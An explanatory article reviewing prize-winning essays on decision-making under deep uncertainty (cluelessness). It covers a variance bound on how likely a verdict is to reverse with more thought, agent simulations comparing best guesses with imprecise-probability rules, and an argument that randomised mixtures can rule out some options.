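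The bound comes from Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can fall a given distance below its average. It uses only the variance, so it holds for a distribution of any shape. If the final verdict were normally distributed, a lead of twice √R would have only about a 2% chance of reversing. With other distributions, the chance can get arbitrarily close to 1 in 5. For example, with v = 2 and R = 1, the final verdict could be just below 0 with a probability of about 1/5 and about 2.5 otherwise.

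West assumes that the group can't predict the direction of its own revisions, which makes R the variance of V. The group should make any change it expects straight away, as with the deadlines in the Thames plan. Revisions that no one can predict from earlier ones are uncorrelated, so the variance of their total is the sum of their expected squares.

A second assumption allows an estimate of R. West thinks people can roughly tell which considerations will change their minds most, and tend to think about those first. The group can then use its past revisions to estimate the size of future ones. Suppose it has revised its estimate by 8, 4, 2 and 1 units. If each future revision is half the one before, their squares add up to ¼ + 1/16 + … = ⅓. With a lead of 3, the chance of a reversal is at most 1/(1 + 27), or about 3.6%. A sudden large revision would raise the estimate of R and make more thinking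 worthwhile, much as a chess engine extends its search when its best move keeps changing.

The bound is useless if the revisions don't shrink. With the same lead of 3 and ten more revisions of about 4 units each to come, R is 160 and the chance of a reversal could be as high as 95%. West accepts that someone who discovers a new consideration of this size every day can't be confident of anything.

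A related inequality uses the same two numbers to limit the value of further thought: even unlimited reflection can improve the choice by at most (√(v² + R) − v)/2 on average. For v = 2 and R = 1, that is about 0.12, or 6% of the present lead. The group should stop thinking if the drawbacks of continuing outweigh that gain.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption about order. A person can rank the considerations on a list by importance, but the switch to chicken wasn't on the group's list. West replies that the ranking only has to be right given what the group believes. In his example, someone choosing between research projects may leave until last the question of which one a friend called Bob finds cooler. If Bob later becomes an influential politician, that question may turn out to have mattered most, but the person had no reason to ask it early, given their own model. Under this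 defence, the bound limits only the chance that the group will change its mind by thinking, not the chance that the campaign will do harm.

A commenter also objected that chess engines can rely on their rules of thumb because developers tuned them on many games, while the future may be unlike anything in the past. West agreed that this is a reason for some scepticism about the estimate of R, but not about the inequality itself. If DiGiovanni's conceptual premise is right, the method fails at an earlier step, because the group has no single estimate v to start from.

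### Agents that wait and agents that act

Another entry, *The Learning Trap* (Pandori, 2026), tested the argument by simulation and reports three models. The AI model Claude Fable 5 wrote the whole essay and the simulation code. Dan Pandori chose the line of criticism from several that Claude had proposed, directed the work, reproduced the results and submitted the essay.

In the first, an agent chooses one of ten projects or a safe option worth 0. Each project's true value per step comes from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so about half the projects do harm. After each step, the agent sees a noisy measure of how well its choice did. The simulation ran 300 times, with 500 steps each.

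| Agent | How it chooses | Average total |
|---|---|---|
| Best guesser | Has a single set of probabilities and tries projects that look promising on them | about 661 |
| Free picker | Has a range of probabilities and picks at random among options that no rival beats across the whole range | about 670 |
| Waiter | Has the same range and acts only if a project looks good even in the worst case | 0 |
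| Random chooser | Picks any project | near 0 |

The waiter never acted in 300 runs, because its range of estimates for every project included negative values at the start and it could narrow the range only by acting. The free picker began with the same beliefs and 11 permissible options. By step 100 it had fewer than two left on average, and by the end it had one. An agent that knew the best project from the start would earn about 770.

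The second model removes the feedback. The agent chooses once between two acts whose values are equal and opposite, has no evidence favouring either, and never sees the result. Over 200,000 trials, best guesses produced an average value of 0.001, the same as coin flips, with a standard error of 0.002. The simulation guarantees this outcome by making the guesses independent of the truth, but it illustrates DiGiovanni's point that writing down a precise number doesn't create knowledge. The essay concedes that he is right about choices of this kind.

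In the third model, an agent can stay in a familiar field, where it earns 1 per step, or enter an unfamiliar one. With probability p, the new field pays 2 per step. Otherwise, the agent suffers a single loss of 50 and goes back. One visit reveals which is true. Over T steps, exploring beats staying at home by

pT − 51(1 − p)

since a bad visit costs 50 and one step's earnings. Exploring is worthwhile if p is above 0.84 when T is 10, above 0.34 when T is 100 and above 0.09 when T is 500. An agent who can say only that p lies between 0.15 and 0.9 should therefore explore if it has 500 steps, because exploring is better even at 0.15. The essay concludes that an agent can compare policies even when it can't compare single acts, and that altruists should favour research and careful entry into unfamiliar fields.

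DiGiovanni replied that he had never recommended waiting, so the first model's result doesn't count against his view. He also pointed out that discovering some new considerations is much easier than discovering all the ones the verdict depends on, whereas in the third model a single visit reveals everything. Nobody knows T, either. If p is 0.15 and T could be anywhere from 100 to 500, exploring gains about 32 at one end of that range and loses about 28 at the other, so the agent again has no clear verdict.

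These replies do not refute the whole essay. In any field where results come back quickly, the waiter's failure is a good reason not to treat incomparability as grounds for caution. A group that tried its beef campaign in one city and counted chicken sales would learn about the effect it had overlooked, but nothing about how the campaign affected the values of people living in the year 3000.

### Ruling out some options

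In an essay that won a $2,500 first prize, Elliott Thornley argues that even someone with very imprecise probabilities can be justified in preferring some acts to others. Suppose an agent knows so little about a claim X that its probability could be anything from below 1% to above 99%. One option saves 100 lives if X is true, another saves 100 if X is false, and a third saves one life for certain. Neither gamble is better than the third option at every probability in that range, so the agent seems unable to rule the third option out.

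But the agent could toss a fair coin to choose between the gambles. If the probability of X is p, the expected number of lives saved is ½ × 100p + ½ × 100(1 − p) = 50. The coin toss is therefore better than saving one life for certain, whatever p is, and the agent is justified in preferring it.

The result generalises. Under standard assumptions, if an option isn't best on any of the agent's probability functions, some random mixture of other options beats it on all of them. Thornley concludes that the agent should avoid such options and choose one that is uniquely best on at least one function. In practice, the agent picks a probability function and maximises expected utility on it, much as a person with ordinary best guesses does.

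Thornley suggests avoiding giving $5 to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, because no amount of reflection would show that $5 was better than both $4.99 and $5.01. This example is less convincing than the one with the coin. If a cent makes no difference, then $5 may tie for best on some function, and the argument doesn't rule out options that tie for best.

The coin toss also brings back the problem of consistency over time. The agent prefers tossing the coin to saving one life for certain. But once the coin has landed, the agent holds one of the two gambles, and it doesn't prefer either of them to saving one life for certain. It can foresee this before the toss, so it has to commit itself to taking whichever gamble the coin selects.

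Aldred and Tremlett report that Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, praised the argument but doubted that being best on one function should count for much. For example, staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be the best act on one function but terrible on another, on which it would be better to leave and campaign for a pause in AI development. Clifton would not let such weak support override other moral views.

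Vinding's essay on degrees of preference shared second place with the defence of bottom-up bracketing, and each won $1,500. The organisers had also offered up to $50,000 for an outstanding entry. The three judges saw some promise in the winning essays but did not award this larger prize, which remains open, because none of the essays had significantly changed their minds. Their unchanged views are only modest evidence for the argument, since one judge was DiGiovanni and the other two had also published work on cluelessness.
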